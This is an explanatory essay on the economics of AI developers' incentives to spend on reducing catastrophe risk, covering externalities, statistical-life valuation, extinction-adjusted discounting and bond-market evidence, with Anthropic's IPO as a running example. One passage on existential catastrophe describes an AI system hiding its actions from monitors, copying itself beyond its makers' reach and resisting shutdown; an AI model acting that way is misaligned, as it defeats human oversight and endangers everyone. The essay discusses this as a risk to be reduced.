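# Private incentives for AI developers to invest in reducing catastrophe risk

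## The decision a developer faces and what counts as under-investment

A company that builds advanced AI can spend money to make a disaster less likely. How much it spends depends partly on what its shareholders would lose in the disaster, which is far less than the rest of the world would lose. Economists commonly worry that a company tends to spend too little on a precaution when it pays the whole cost and other people get most of the benefit. The size of the shortfall depends on how much the shareholders would lose, how much everyone else would lose, and how much each dollar spent reduces the chance of disaster.

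### The company and the catastrophe

A developer here is a company that trains and deploys the most capable AI systems, and its owners are the people and institutions that hold its shares. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, is a convenient example because it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, based on shares outstanding at the $83 offer price. Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of that. The shares opened at $111.50 and, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), hovered around $95 by the afternoon. The value of the owners' stake therefore moved by more than $200 billion within hours, so any single figure for it is rough.

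The people who own Anthropic are only partly the same as the people who run it. The seven co-founders hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust's share carries no claim on profits. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares. The baseline model leaves this out and treats the owners as a single decision-maker.

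A developer chooses its safety spending, x, which covers the money, computing power and staff time it uses, and the delay it accepts, to lower the chance of catastrophe. Delay is the hardest of these to see in its accounts, because the cost is revenue the developer never receives. On the day Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary", in a message that Hindustan Times reproduced in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If he keeps that promise, the delay counts toward x, as a researcher's salary does.

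The catastrophes come in two kinds. A survivable catastrophe does more damage than the developer's assets could pay for, but courts, markets and most people remain afterwards. An example is a pandemic started by someone who used a model to design the pathogen. Anthropic names the design of biological weapons as a possible misuse of AI in its prospectus (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). For scale, the Stanford economist Charles Jones attributes 1.3 million American deaths and a loss of nearly 4% of American GDP to Covid-19 (Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*). At $10 million a life, a figure explained below, those deaths alone come to $13 trillion, or about twelve times Anthropic's value at its offer price.

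An existential catastrophe kills everyone, including the developer's owners, or permanently ends human control. The usual example is an AI system that hides what it is doing from its monitors, copies itself to computers its makers cannot reach, and keeps acting when they try to shut it down. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. It reports that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the dangerous behaviour in time. The model below takes the probability of catastrophe as an input, so readers who think it unlikely can use a small number.

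### The baseline model

Write δ(x) for the chance of catastrophe when the developer spends x, and δ0 for the chance when it spends nothing. Let V, the private stake, be what the owners would lose in the catastrophe, and H, the external loss, what everyone else would lose in the same event. The owners pay x for certain and lose V with probability δ(x), so they choose x to minimise

x + δ(x)V.

One more dollar of safety costs a dollar and lowers the expected loss by −δ'(x)V. Here δ'(x) is the change in the probability per extra dollar, a negative number, hence the minus sign. As long as the dollar saves more than a dollar, the owners keep spending. They stop where

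−δ'(x)V = 1.

Someone choosing on behalf of society pays the same x but counts everybody's loss, and so stops where

−δ'(x)(V + H) = 1.

The best safety measures presumably come first, so each further dollar reduces risk by less. Because that reduction is multiplied by V + H for society but only by V for the owners, the best x for society is larger than the best x for the owners. Under-investment is the difference between the two. If even the first dollar saves the owners less than a dollar, they spend nothing, and under-investment equals the entire amount that is best for society.

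To get numbers out of this, the function δ needs a shape. Jones uses one in which spending can remove only part of the risk. In slightly simplified form,

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0e^(−αx),

where φ is the share of the risk that money can remove and α measures how fast money removes it. Put this into the two conditions and the avoidable risk that the owners leave in place comes out at 1/(αV), against 1/(α(V + H)) for society. The spending gap is ln((V + H)/V)/α. So the excess risk grows in proportion to the ratio of the stakes, but the missing money grows only with its logarithm. A developer can be a fairly modest sum short of the right spending and still leave many times too much risk.

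In the pandemic example, V is $1.1 trillion and H is $13 trillion, and we assume for now that the pandemic would wipe out the shares completely. We use Jones's baseline values, a 1% risk of which half is avoidable, purely as an illustration, since he chose them for extinction. If every $1 billion of safety spending halves the avoidable risk, the owners spend $1.9 billion and leave an avoidable risk of 0.13%. Society would want $5.6 billion spent, which would reduce that risk to 0.01%. The additional $3.7 billion would cut expected losses by about $17 billion. If each halving costs $5 billion, the owners spend nothing, and society would want $16.4 billion spent. The gap therefore depends on α as much as on the stakes. Nobody knows which halving cost is closer to the truth, or whether safety spending reduces risk this smoothly.

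*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a more ordinary hazard, the cyberattacks a firm exposes itself to by deploying AI. The firm counts its own expected loss, pL, while a social planner counts (1 + e)pL, where e is the harm to outsiders per dollar of harm to the firm. This is the baseline with H = eV. The planner never deploys more AI than the firm does, and sometimes deploys none where the firm would still deploy some.

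### Externality and public good

Economists call H an externality, meaning harm to people who have no part in a decision, which the decision-maker has no reason to count. This is why H is missing from the owners' condition. Making the developer pay for the harm would move the loss from H into V. If the developer had to pay for all of the harm and was able to, the two conditions would be the same. The main reason to doubt that it could pay in full is that it might go bankrupt.

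H includes the owners of rival developers. Anthropic, for example, told investors that it could face public backlash and sweeping regulation after a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). On some ethical views, H also includes people not yet born, who cannot sue or buy shares.

A public good is something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be excluded from. A lower δ fits this definition because everyone faces the same probability of catastrophe. Suppose N people each value their own escape at v. A person paying alone stops where −δ'(x)v = 1, but if they all agreed to pay together, they would continue until −δ'(x)Nv = 1. The shortfall from leaving each person to act alone therefore grows with the size of the group, which for an existential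 catastrophe is all of humanity. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister and economist Andrew Leigh, applies the same reasoning to governments, since a country that pays for mitigation lowers the risk for every other country, which gives each a reason to wait for the others.

Shareholders are also in this position. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), investors pay for AI capacity, and more capacity raises the probability of a loss they all share. Each investor treats this risk as fixed because their own money barely affects it, but their combined investment increases it considerably.

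Firms do not necessarily spend too little on every kind of safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. The supplier may under-invest because it does not capture the full value of its safety work, but the competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The harms in Tsoy's analysis are toxicity, misuse and misinformation, which customers can notice and avoid. Customers are much less able to reduce the risk of extinction by choosing a different product.

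### Accepting a risk and paying to reduce one

A developer decides both how much risk to accept for the sake of gains and how much to spend on reducing risk, and its incentives differ between the two decisions. People who think developers' incentives are roughly sound often argue that the builders of AI already have good reason to be careful, because they would get rich if it went well and die with everyone else if it went badly. This argument has some force, but it concerns the first decision.

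In his 2024 paper, Jones asks what chance of killing everyone would be worth taking for much faster growth. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary for non-economists, gives his rule, which is to keep the AI running until the value of life reaches the ratio of the growth benefit to the risk. With 30% annual growth and a 1% annual risk, that ratio is 30. As people get richer, their lives become worth more to them in money, and at some point further growth stops being worth the risk. In his 2025 paper, Jones takes the development of AI for granted and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In most of its scenarios, the answer is at least 1% of GDP a year.

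Suppose that deploying a system brings the world a gain G, of which the developer captures a share s, and adds a chance δ of a catastrophe in which the developer would lose V and everyone else would lose H. The developer deploys if sG > δV, while society would want it to deploy if G > δ(V + H). The two tests give the same answer if the developer's share of the gain equals its share of the loss, V/(V + H). If its share of the gain is larger, the developer is too willing to deploy. If its share is smaller, it is too cautious, which is quite possible for a company whose customers keep most of the benefit. When the developer invests an amount x in reducing risk, however, it bears the entire cost and receives only the fraction V/(V + H) of the benefit, so it always errs towards investing too little.

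Even the decision to accept risk often goes wrong in practice, because the person deciding can get a much larger share of the gain than of the loss. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes someone who must either deploy the largest model yet built or cancel the project, and who sees a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. This person cares about the future of humanity more than most people would, but less than ten times as much as about their own career. Avoiding a 1% risk to that future is therefore worth less to them than a tenth of their career. Cancelling would damage their career badly, by more than a tenth, so they deploy the model.

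*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two competing firms. A firm that counts its own ruin in full will deploy only if the prize is worth at least (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where I is the investment, π the chance that deployment goes safely and D the cost of ruin to one firm. A planner counts D twice because both firms go down together. With I at 1, D at 10 and π at 0.9, the firm needs a prize of about 2.2 and the planner about 3.3. This comparison counts only the two firms' losses. Including losses to the rest of the world would make the planner's threshold much higher.

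### Putting a price on the risk of death

Share prices measure only part of V, because in an existential catastrophe the owners also lose their lives, as does everyone counted in H. Economists convert these deaths to dollars using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of that reduction.

Consider a person with wealth w, a risk of death p and no heirs, for whom money left behind has no value. Let u(w) be the person's wellbeing if alive with wealth w, and u(dead) the corresponding figure for death. Expected wellbeing is

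(1 − p)u(w) + p·u(dead).

A small cut dp in the risk raises this by (u(w) − u(dead))dp. Giving up a small sum dw lowers it by (1 − p)u'(w)dw, where u'(w) is the wellbeing that one more dollar brings. The factor (1 − p) appears because the person misses the money only if they live. The most they will pay is the sum at which the gain and the loss are equal, and dividing that sum by the cut in risk gives

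VSL = (u(w) − u(dead)) / ((1 − p)u'(w)).

The numerator is everything the person loses by dying, and the denominator is what a dollar is worth to them now, weighted by the probability that they live to spend it.

American agencies use a value of a statistical life (VSL) of around $10 million when they write safety rules. A person with that VSL would pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, and $100,000 to remove a 1% risk. Jones notes that $100,000 is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000, but the payment protects perhaps forty years of life. The VSL is a rate for small changes, so applying it to a 1% risk is somewhat inaccurate. Someone who pays $100,000 has less money left, so each remaining dollar matters more and they would pay less for each further reduction in risk, though this correction is negligible for a billionaire founder.

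The VSL also fits into the baseline model. Jones's condition for optimal spending is u'(c) = −δ'(x)βU, where c is consumption today, U is wellbeing over the rest of one's life, and β discounts that wellbeing because it comes later. Dividing both sides by u'(c) gives −δ'(x)·(βU/u'(c)) = 1. This is the owners' condition with the money value of the remaining years of life in place of V.

### What moves the private stake

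So far V has been a fixed number, but in practice several factors change it or change how much safety spending it justifies. Shares pay out only in survival states, the possible futures in which the firm and its owners still exist. This affects how much a risk to everybody can lower share values today, so investors may or may not mark down a developer that makes extinction more likely. In a survivable catastrophe, bankruptcy caps the owners' loss however large H is. The private and social values of avoiding death also differ, partly because of the (1 − p) in the VSL formula, though very rich owners may fear for their own lives enough to make up some of the difference. A rival who might cause the same catastrophe weakens the link between one developer's spending and the total risk. Customers, insurers and governments can increase a developer's losses from carelessness if they notice it in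 time.

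## What changes when assets are worth something only if the firm survives

A share in an AI developer pays out only if the firm survives. Safety spending makes survival more likely, so owners have a reason to fund it. People sometimes miss this and conclude that owners will discount safety spending, since they would own nothing after a catastrophe and might be dead.

Suppose a developer worth $100 million faces a 10% chance of catastrophe, which a $1 million safeguard would cut to 5%. Its owners care only about what their shares are worth if the firm survives. Without the safeguard, they have a 90% chance of holding $100 million, an expected value of $90 million. With it, they have a 95% chance of holding $99 million, an expected value of $94.05 million, so they buy the safeguard.

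The claim is partly true, but it mixes four effects. The owners' loss is capped. The money they spend on safety might have become worthless anyway. A continuing risk of extinction makes distant profits worth less today. Something else may destroy the firm even if its own precautions work. The second effect raises safety spending and the others lower it, by very different amounts.

### The loss has a ceiling

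A catastrophe can reduce V to zero but no lower. Suppose that in the example above, the rest of the world would lose $1.2 billion, about twelve times the firm's value, as in the pandemic case. The safeguard is then worth $65 million to society (5% of $1.3 billion) but $5 million to the owners (5% of $100 million). If it costs $20 million, the owners turn it down.

This holds whether or not anyone is left to sue. After a survivable catastrophe, a developer is liable only up to what it can pay, and the victims bear the rest of the loss, according to the legal publication Lawfare. After an existential one, there are no courts, and society's loss is a far larger multiple of the developer's. At $10 million a life, the deaths of the roughly 340 million people in the United States alone would be a loss of $3,400 trillion, about 3,000 times what Anthropic was worth at its offer price.

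The remaining incentive is positive, and it can be strong if the risk is high. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and if either firm's capabilities get ahead of it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's payoff is its discounted profit, weighted at each date by the chance that no disaster has happened yet. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they can hold back without a government requiring it.

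Two evenly matched firms do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing if the yearly risk from racing exceeds the extra profit growth it brings. If their profits would grow by 8% a year with racing and by 4% at the safe pace, the prospect of losing their own profits deters them only when racing carries a disaster risk of more than 4% a year, or about one in three over a decade. (If the risk changes over time, the comparison uses the constant risk that would reduce the value of racing by the same amount.) Few people outside the two firms would accept those odds for four points of profit growth. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms counted any of the losses to society. Whether either firm can trust the other to hold back is a separate problem.

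### Money that would have been worthless anyway

In the baseline model the owners minimise x + δ(x)V, which charges them x in every future, including the futures in which the firm is wiped out. But a dollar the firm had kept would have vanished in the catastrophe along with everything else. Owners who count only survival states should instead maximise

(1 − δ(x))(V − x),

and they stop spending where

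−δ'(x)(V − x) = 1 − δ(x).

The right-hand side is the owners' real cost of spending a dollar on safety. If δ is 10%, that cost is 90 cents, because there is a 10% chance that the dollar would have been worth nothing. The left-hand side is slightly smaller than in the baseline, since a catastrophe can't destroy money already spent on safety. The owners will spend more than in the baseline if, at the baseline optimum, x is smaller than δ(x)V, the expected loss that remains after the spending.

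For the $100 million firm, this raises the most the owners would pay for the safeguard from $5 million to $5.26 million. In the pandemic example, with a 1% risk and a halving cost of $1 billion, the owners spend $1.9 billion in the baseline and only about $7 million more when they allow for the futures in which the money would be worthless. If the initial risk is 20% and half of it is avoidable, they leave a total risk of about 10%, spending $6.3 billion in the baseline and about $150 million more when they allow for those futures. This 2% increase in spending removes about a tenth of the avoidable risk they would otherwise have left.

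This assumes that the money would otherwise have stayed in the firm until the catastrophe. If the owners could have taken it as a dividend and enjoyed it for some years, a dollar spent on safety costs them closer to a full dollar. In a survivable catastrophe, they may even keep a dividend they haven't spent, because it no longer belongs to the firm. When the money would have stayed in the firm, the lower cost of safety to the owners acts as a subsidy to precaution, similar to one the economist T. Randolph Beard found in his model of bankruptcy.

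### The dead-anyway effect

Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call the personal version of this the dead-anyway effect. A person who is likely to die has little use for money in the futures where he dies, so he will pay more for a given improvement in his chances of survival.

They illustrate it with Russian roulette. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had observed that people value removing one of four bullets from a six-chamber gun less than removing the only bullet. Pratt and Zeckhauser reply that a rational player should pay more to remove one of the four, since he would still have an even chance of dying and leaving his money unspent. Suppose he has no heirs and we set his wellbeing when dead at zero. Removing one of four bullets raises his chance of survival from a third to a half, so he would pay until life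 on his remaining money was two-thirds as good as before. Removing the only bullet raises it from five-sixths to certainty, so he would stop paying when life was five-sixths as good.

The (1 − p) in the VSL formula determines the size of the effect. For a person with no heirs and no insurance, Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, show that willingness to pay is inversely proportional to the chance of survival. A VSL of $10 million at negligible risk rises to $11.1 million at a 10% risk of death and $20 million at 50%.

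These figures are for small improvements. For larger ones, the payment noticeably reduces the buyer's wealth, which works in the opposite direction by lowering what he will offer for further reductions in risk. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the high-payment effect. In one example, a person with wealth of 50 would pay 15.7 to cut his risk of death from 25% to 18.75%, leaving him with 34.3. They also consider a population of 100 in which one death is expected, and vary how many people share the risk. People offer more in total to remove a tenth of the risk when it falls on a few of them, but more to remove a quarter when everyone shares it.

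Having heirs can reverse the effect. Suppose a person's income stops at death and he cannot buy life insurance. His family may then need a dollar more after his death than he needs it while alive, and in that case a higher risk makes him less willing to spend it. This might be why the evidence is mixed. Breyer and Felder cite a survey by Smith and Desvousges in which people usually offered to pay more when the initial risk was smaller, and a panel study by Breyer and Grabka that found no significant effect of age or recent hospital stays on the value people put on money.

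Extinction is closer to Pratt and Zeckhauser's simple case than ordinary illness is, because nobody would have heirs and nobody could insure against it by buying an annuity. An annuity can pay its survivors well because the members who die leave their money in the pool, but extinction would leave no survivors to collect.

In the case of extinction, the dead-anyway effect is a reason for society to spend more, as well as for the owners to spend more. Pratt and Zeckhauser don't want a government to copy the spending of a dying patient, because his dollars are nearly worthless to him and the government is spending the money of taxpayers who will mostly live. They would correct his willingness to pay by comparing what a dollar is worth to him with what it is worth to people in general. When everyone faces the same risk, those two values are the same and no correction is needed. Extinction is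 such a risk, since it would make the taxpayers' dollars worthless in exactly the same futures as the owners' dollars.

### Extinction risk as part of the discount rate

A risk of extinction that continues year after year works like an addition to the interest rate. Let r be the interest rate and M the yearly chance of extinction. A dollar due in t years arrives only if humanity is still there, which has probability e^(−Mt), so today it is worth

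e^(−(r + M)t).

At 5% interest, a dollar due in 20 years is worth 37 cents today if there is no extinction risk, 30 cents if the risk is 1% a year, and 5 cents if it is 10% a year. The same holds for any danger that would end the firm's profits for good, even if most people survived it.

Extinction risk lowers V because much of a developer's value lies in profits it hasn't made yet. Suppose a firm will earn $1 a year for as long as the world lasts. At a 5% interest rate, it is worth $20 if there is no extinction risk, $16.67 if the risk is 1% a year, and $6.67 if the risk is 10% a year. At 10% risk, its owners have only a third as much to lose as they would with no risk. This example doesn't show whether stock markets price shares this way.

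Discounting also makes the timing of the danger matter. AI Impacts lists risk in the distant future as one condition under which someone who strongly dislikes extinction might still contribute to it, because the benefits come first. Fudenberg and Koh find that a higher discount rate favours racing over restraint. In their model, the risk can build up as the gap between capabilities and safety grows, so impatient firms collect profits early and give less weight to the greater danger that comes later.

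### The Paradox of Doom

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, extend this reasoning to conclude that a greater threat of extinction gives people less incentive to prevent it. In their model, humanity faces a chance M of extinction in each period, and if it survives, each person faces a separate chance m of dying. Neither chance changes over time or with age, and people discount the future only because of these two risks.

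A selfish person in this model gives next year's wellbeing a weight of

(1 − M)(1 − m).

The two risks enter in the same way, since it makes no difference to a selfish person whether anyone else dies too. Now suppose people care about their descendants' wellbeing as much as their own, and let b be the birth rate. While humanity lasts, the size of the family changes each year by a factor of (1 − m)(1 + b), so the weight on next year becomes

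(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b).

If births exactly replace deaths, the last two factors multiply to one, leaving only 1 − M. Individual mortality drops out because someone in the family will be alive to enjoy whatever its members save. Growiec and Prettner assume the family is large enough never to die out by chance. Births cannot offset extinction, because extinction would kill the descendants as well.

If ordinary mortality and extinction risk are each 1% a year, the selfish person discounts the future by about 2% a year and the head of the family by 1%. The head of the family's rate stays at 1% if ordinary mortality doubles and births rise to match, but it rises to 2% if the extinction risk doubles.

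Growiec and Prettner try other assumptions about altruism. From what they call the selfish-gene perspective, a child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so one birth doesn't fully make up for one death, and some of the individual mortality stays in the discount rate. Caring about average wellbeing in each period instead of the total makes no difference if the population is constant. M remains in full under all of these assumptions, and it also remains for a social planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing.

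In the model, people act on the risk they believe in, which may differ from the true risk. Growiec and Prettner think that governments currently behave as if M were about zero. If people came to believe that M was higher, they would become more impatient and less willing to invest in anything with a distant payoff, including the prevention of extinction, so the danger would grow.

The model does not establish that last step. M is a constant in it, and nobody can spend anything to lower it. Once people can, the answer depends on what their money buys. Take the firm that earns $1 a year, again at 5% interest:

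| What the spending does to the yearly extinction risk | Worth to the owners if the risk is 1% | Worth to the owners if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by a tenth of a percentage point | $0.28 | $0.04 |
| Halves it | $1.52 | $3.33 |
| Removes it | $3.33 | $13.33 |

The paradox holds for a small fixed cut in risk, which adds little extra time when the world is likely to end soon anyway. But for a measure that halves or eliminates the risk, the incentive is stronger in the more dangerous world. We think many safety measures are closer to this second kind. A better monitoring system, for example, would presumably catch some proportion of the dangerous behaviour, and so prevent more catastrophes when the risk is higher. Jones makes the same assumption about spending, but for a single period of danger, and finds the opposite of the paradox. Doubling the initial extinction risk from 0.5%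 to 1% raises the best level of spending from 8.3% of GDP to 15.8%.

Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for interventions that people believe will work, since people could then approve the intervention and lower their estimate of M at the same time. This exception is very large, because nobody pays for a safety measure they expect to fail. The paradox is more convincing for someone who thinks extinction is likely whatever anyone does, and so sees little point in a twenty-year research programme.

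The size of the effect also depends on how impatient people already were. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis in which the average yearly discount rate in experiments was about 33%, compared with around 5% in macroeconomic models. At a 5% discount rate, an extinction risk of 1% a year reduces the value of a permanent income by 17%. At 33%, the same risk reduces it by only 3%, because someone that impatient already values the distant future very little.

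### Dangers from other sources

A developer can make its own systems perfectly safe and still lose everything to a catastrophe that somebody else causes. If others cause one with probability 20%, there is a 20% chance that the developer's own precautions save nothing, so the safeguard that was worth $5 million to the owners is now worth $4 million.

Health economists call this the problem of competing risks. Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997) write in *Health investment complementarities under competing risks* that "an individual cannot die twice", so people don't waste effort on causes of death that aren't the most immediate. Protecting a child against tetanus is worth less if measles is likely to kill the child first. A measles vaccine therefore makes protection against other diseases more worthwhile, so Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999) argue in *Longevity Complementarities under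 Competing Risks* that judging a health programme only by the disease it targets may significantly underestimate its benefit. For an AI developer, a fall in the risk from others from 20% to 10% would raise the benefit of its own safety work by an eighth. It might not spend more as a result, though. Fwu-Ranq Chang found that health investments reinforce one another under some conditions but can become substitutes under others.

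The risk of commercial failure, like the risk from another AI system, can reduce what a firm gains from preventing a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI startups must grow quickly or lose their investors, and that this pressure pushes their care against rare disasters even further below the efficient level. Competing risks may be part of the reason. A startup with a 30% chance of failing for ordinary commercial reasons has 30% less to gain from preventing a later catastrophe.

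The bomb that destroyed a Pan Am flight over Scotland in 1988 came from a connecting airline with loose security, according to Wharton Magazine's *At Risk*. Pan Am's own baggage checks gave only limited protection against bags that another airline had let through. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2002) treats this as one of a family of problems in which a disaster can happen only once and each party's incentive to prevent it depends on what the others do.

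There is a complication here that the simple figure of one-fifth leaves out. If a catastrophe caused by others would make the owners' money worthless too, it reduces the cost of safety as well as the benefit. Write q for the probability that others cause a catastrophe, and assume that it is independent of the developer's own risk. Owners who count only survival states then maximise

(1 − q)(1 − δ(x))(V − x).

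The factor (1 − q) multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't change the best x, and the owners would still pay up to $5.26 million for the safeguard. The benefit falls by a full fifth only if they could have enjoyed the money before the catastrophe or kept it afterwards. But in that case a dollar of safety costs them a full dollar, without the discount described earlier. That discount applies because the dollar might have become worthless, so the same dollar cannot also be subject to the full reduction for dangers from other sources.

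It is also easy to count one danger twice by including it in both the discount rate and q. A risk of 1% a year adds up to 18% over 20 years, so including it in the discount rate reduces the value of a dollar due in 20 years from 37 cents to 30, nearly the same reduction as q = 20%. Jones leaves other existential risks out of his calculations. He notes that they could be added through the discount factor and would make little difference to his calibration if they are small.

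### How the sizes compare

The table shows the most that the owners of the $100 million firm would pay for the safeguard, which cuts the risk from 10% to 5%. In the rows with a yearly extinction risk, the $100 million is the present value of profits due in 20 years, discounted at 5% interest but not for the risk of extinction.

| Who pays, and under what assumption | Most they would pay |
|---|---|
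| Society, counting everyone's losses | $65 million |
| Owners, in the baseline model | $5 million |
| Owners, if money they keep would become worthless | $5.3 million |
| Owners, with a separate extinction risk of 1% a year | $4.1 million |
| Owners, with a separate extinction risk of 10% a year | $0.7 million |
| Owners, if others cause a catastrophe with probability 20% | $4 million |

At moderate levels of risk, the owners' valuation rises or falls by up to about a fifth, whereas the ceiling on their loss divides it by thirteen. The ceiling also has the larger effect on total spending in the pandemic example, where $1 billion halves the avoidable risk. It reduces spending by $3.7 billion, whereas a yearly extinction risk of 1% over 20 years reduces it by about $0.3 billion, as does a 20% risk from others if the owners could have enjoyed the money first.

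Discounting can matter as much as the ceiling only when the extinction risk is extreme. In that example, a risk of 10% a year for 20 years would cut the owners' spending by $2.9 billion, more than the $1.9 billion they would otherwise have spent, so they would spend nothing. That risk would also mean an 86% chance that humanity goes extinct within those 20 years.

Existential catastrophes give another reason to put the ceiling first. A social planner's money would become worthless in the same futures as the owners' money, the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model also discounts for extinction, and other dangers reduce the benefit of prevention for everybody. These effects change how much society should spend, but most of the gap between that amount and what the owners would choose comes from H, which the owners leave out.

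## Whether investors and share prices reward lower extinction risk

If investors came to believe that an AI developer worth $1 trillion had cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, its value should rise by about 1%, or $10 billion, and its owners could sell at the higher price straight away rather than wait decades to benefit. But the stock market rewards such a cut poorly, because the cut also raises the value of nearly every other asset, giving the developer no advantage over other companies, and because many of the investors who bid for Anthropic in autumn 2026 seem not to have considered extinction at all.

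### Why extinction risk cancels out of relative prices

Suppose an asset will pay Y dollars on some future date. In standard financial theory, its price today is

P = E[ZY],

where E is an average over all possible futures, weighted by their probabilities, and Z is what an extra dollar in each future is worth to investors now. Z is high in futures where investors are poor and low in futures where they are rich. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that Z is zero after human extinction, provided investors place no value on payments that nobody would be alive to receive. If δ is the chance of extinction before the payment date, the price becomes

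P = (1 − δ) × E[ZY | survival].

The factor 1 − δ is the same for every asset that pays on that date. Dividing the price of asset A by the price of asset B therefore removes it:

P_A / P_B = E[ZY_A | survival] / E[ZY_B | survival].

Extinction risk lowers the prices of a company's shares and bonds by the same proportion, because extinction would make both worthless. Anthropic has issued both, and thezvi writes that they "perform identically" if its AI kills everyone. If a share would cost $100 and a bond $50 with no extinction risk, a 10% risk would lower them to $90 and $45, and the share would still cost as much as two bonds.

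Anyone whose pay depends on relative performance has less incentive to reward lower extinction risk. A fund manager whose clients compare her with a stock index gains nothing when a developer makes extinction less likely, because the index rises as much as her fund does.

The cancellation is exact only for payments due on the same date. A yearly risk of extinction reduces the value of distant payments more than near ones. It should therefore lower the price of a developer's shares more than the price of a short-term bond, but about as much as the price of any other shares whose profits are equally distant.

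### Extinction risk and interest rates

When all long-lived assets become cheaper, interest rates rise. A bond that pays one dollar next year and costs 98 cents today yields 2%. With a 10% chance of extinction during the year, the same bond should cost about 88 cents and yield 13%. These are real rates, meaning rates after inflation.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this to ask what markets believe about AI. Their starting point is the formula

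r = ρ + g/σ,

where r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending between years. ρ is how heavily they discount the future, which includes the chance that they will not live to see it. With ρ at 1%, σ at 1 and growth at 1%, the interest rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. Extinction risk also raises r, through ρ. People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead.

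A bond-market interest rate therefore already includes whatever extinction risk bond traders believe in. An analyst who discounts Anthropic's future profits at that rate and then makes a separate deduction for the same risk counts it twice.

In an early 2023 essay that later became a paper, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI, whether beneficial or fatal, was unlikely to arrive in that time, or markets were badly wrong about it. The argument that extinction risk raises interest rates needs fewer assumptions than the argument that fast growth does. Fast growth may not make people save less if AI brings new goods that they badly want, or if they care mainly about being richer than their neighbours. Chow and colleagues find that extinction risk raises rates in every model they examine.

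This argument is weak because it assumes that someone would correct the price. A trader who thinks rates are too low can short long-term bonds, selling borrowed bonds in the hope of buying them back for less. She profits only if other investors come to agree with her before the catastrophe. If extinction comes first, she never collects, and if neither happens, she may pay interest on the position for decades. She could instead borrow for 30 years and spend the money now, but few lenders would allow this without collateral, and she would have to repay the loan if humanity survived. Traders can correct a mispriced share much more easily. Low rates are fairly good evidence that the people who hold most of the money don't expect to die soon, but much weaker evidence that they have considered the question carefully.

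More recently, Andrews and Farboodi studied how yields on long-term American government bonds moved around 30 model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The simple theory predicts that yields should rise instead if better AI means faster growth or more danger.

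In a simplified version of Andrews and Farboodi's model, the average AI release lowered either investors' expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Extreme outcomes include both unlimited plenty and extinction, because an extra dollar would be worthless in either. In the 2025 version of the paper, Andrews and Farboodi call these "bliss" and "doom" and show that asset prices can't be used to distinguish them. A fall in the estimated chance of an extreme outcome is hard to believe as the explanation. If all 30 releases had lasting effects of that size, investors must have initially put the yearly chance of bliss or doom at 3% or more, and each new model must have made them think it less likely.

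Lower yields could also reflect optimism about AI. Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes government debt safer, because tax revenue rises with the economy while most spending does not. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt. Investors who expected faster growth would therefore accept lower yields.

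Caleb Maresca of New York University has modeled AI both raising and lowering interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), rates rise before the AI arrives because households expect their wealth to determine how much of the AI workforce they will control. In a later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The bond manager PIMCO, in *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, also interprets the market evidence as pointing to lower rates in the medium term. Low rates are therefore weaker evidence about AI than they seemed in 2023.

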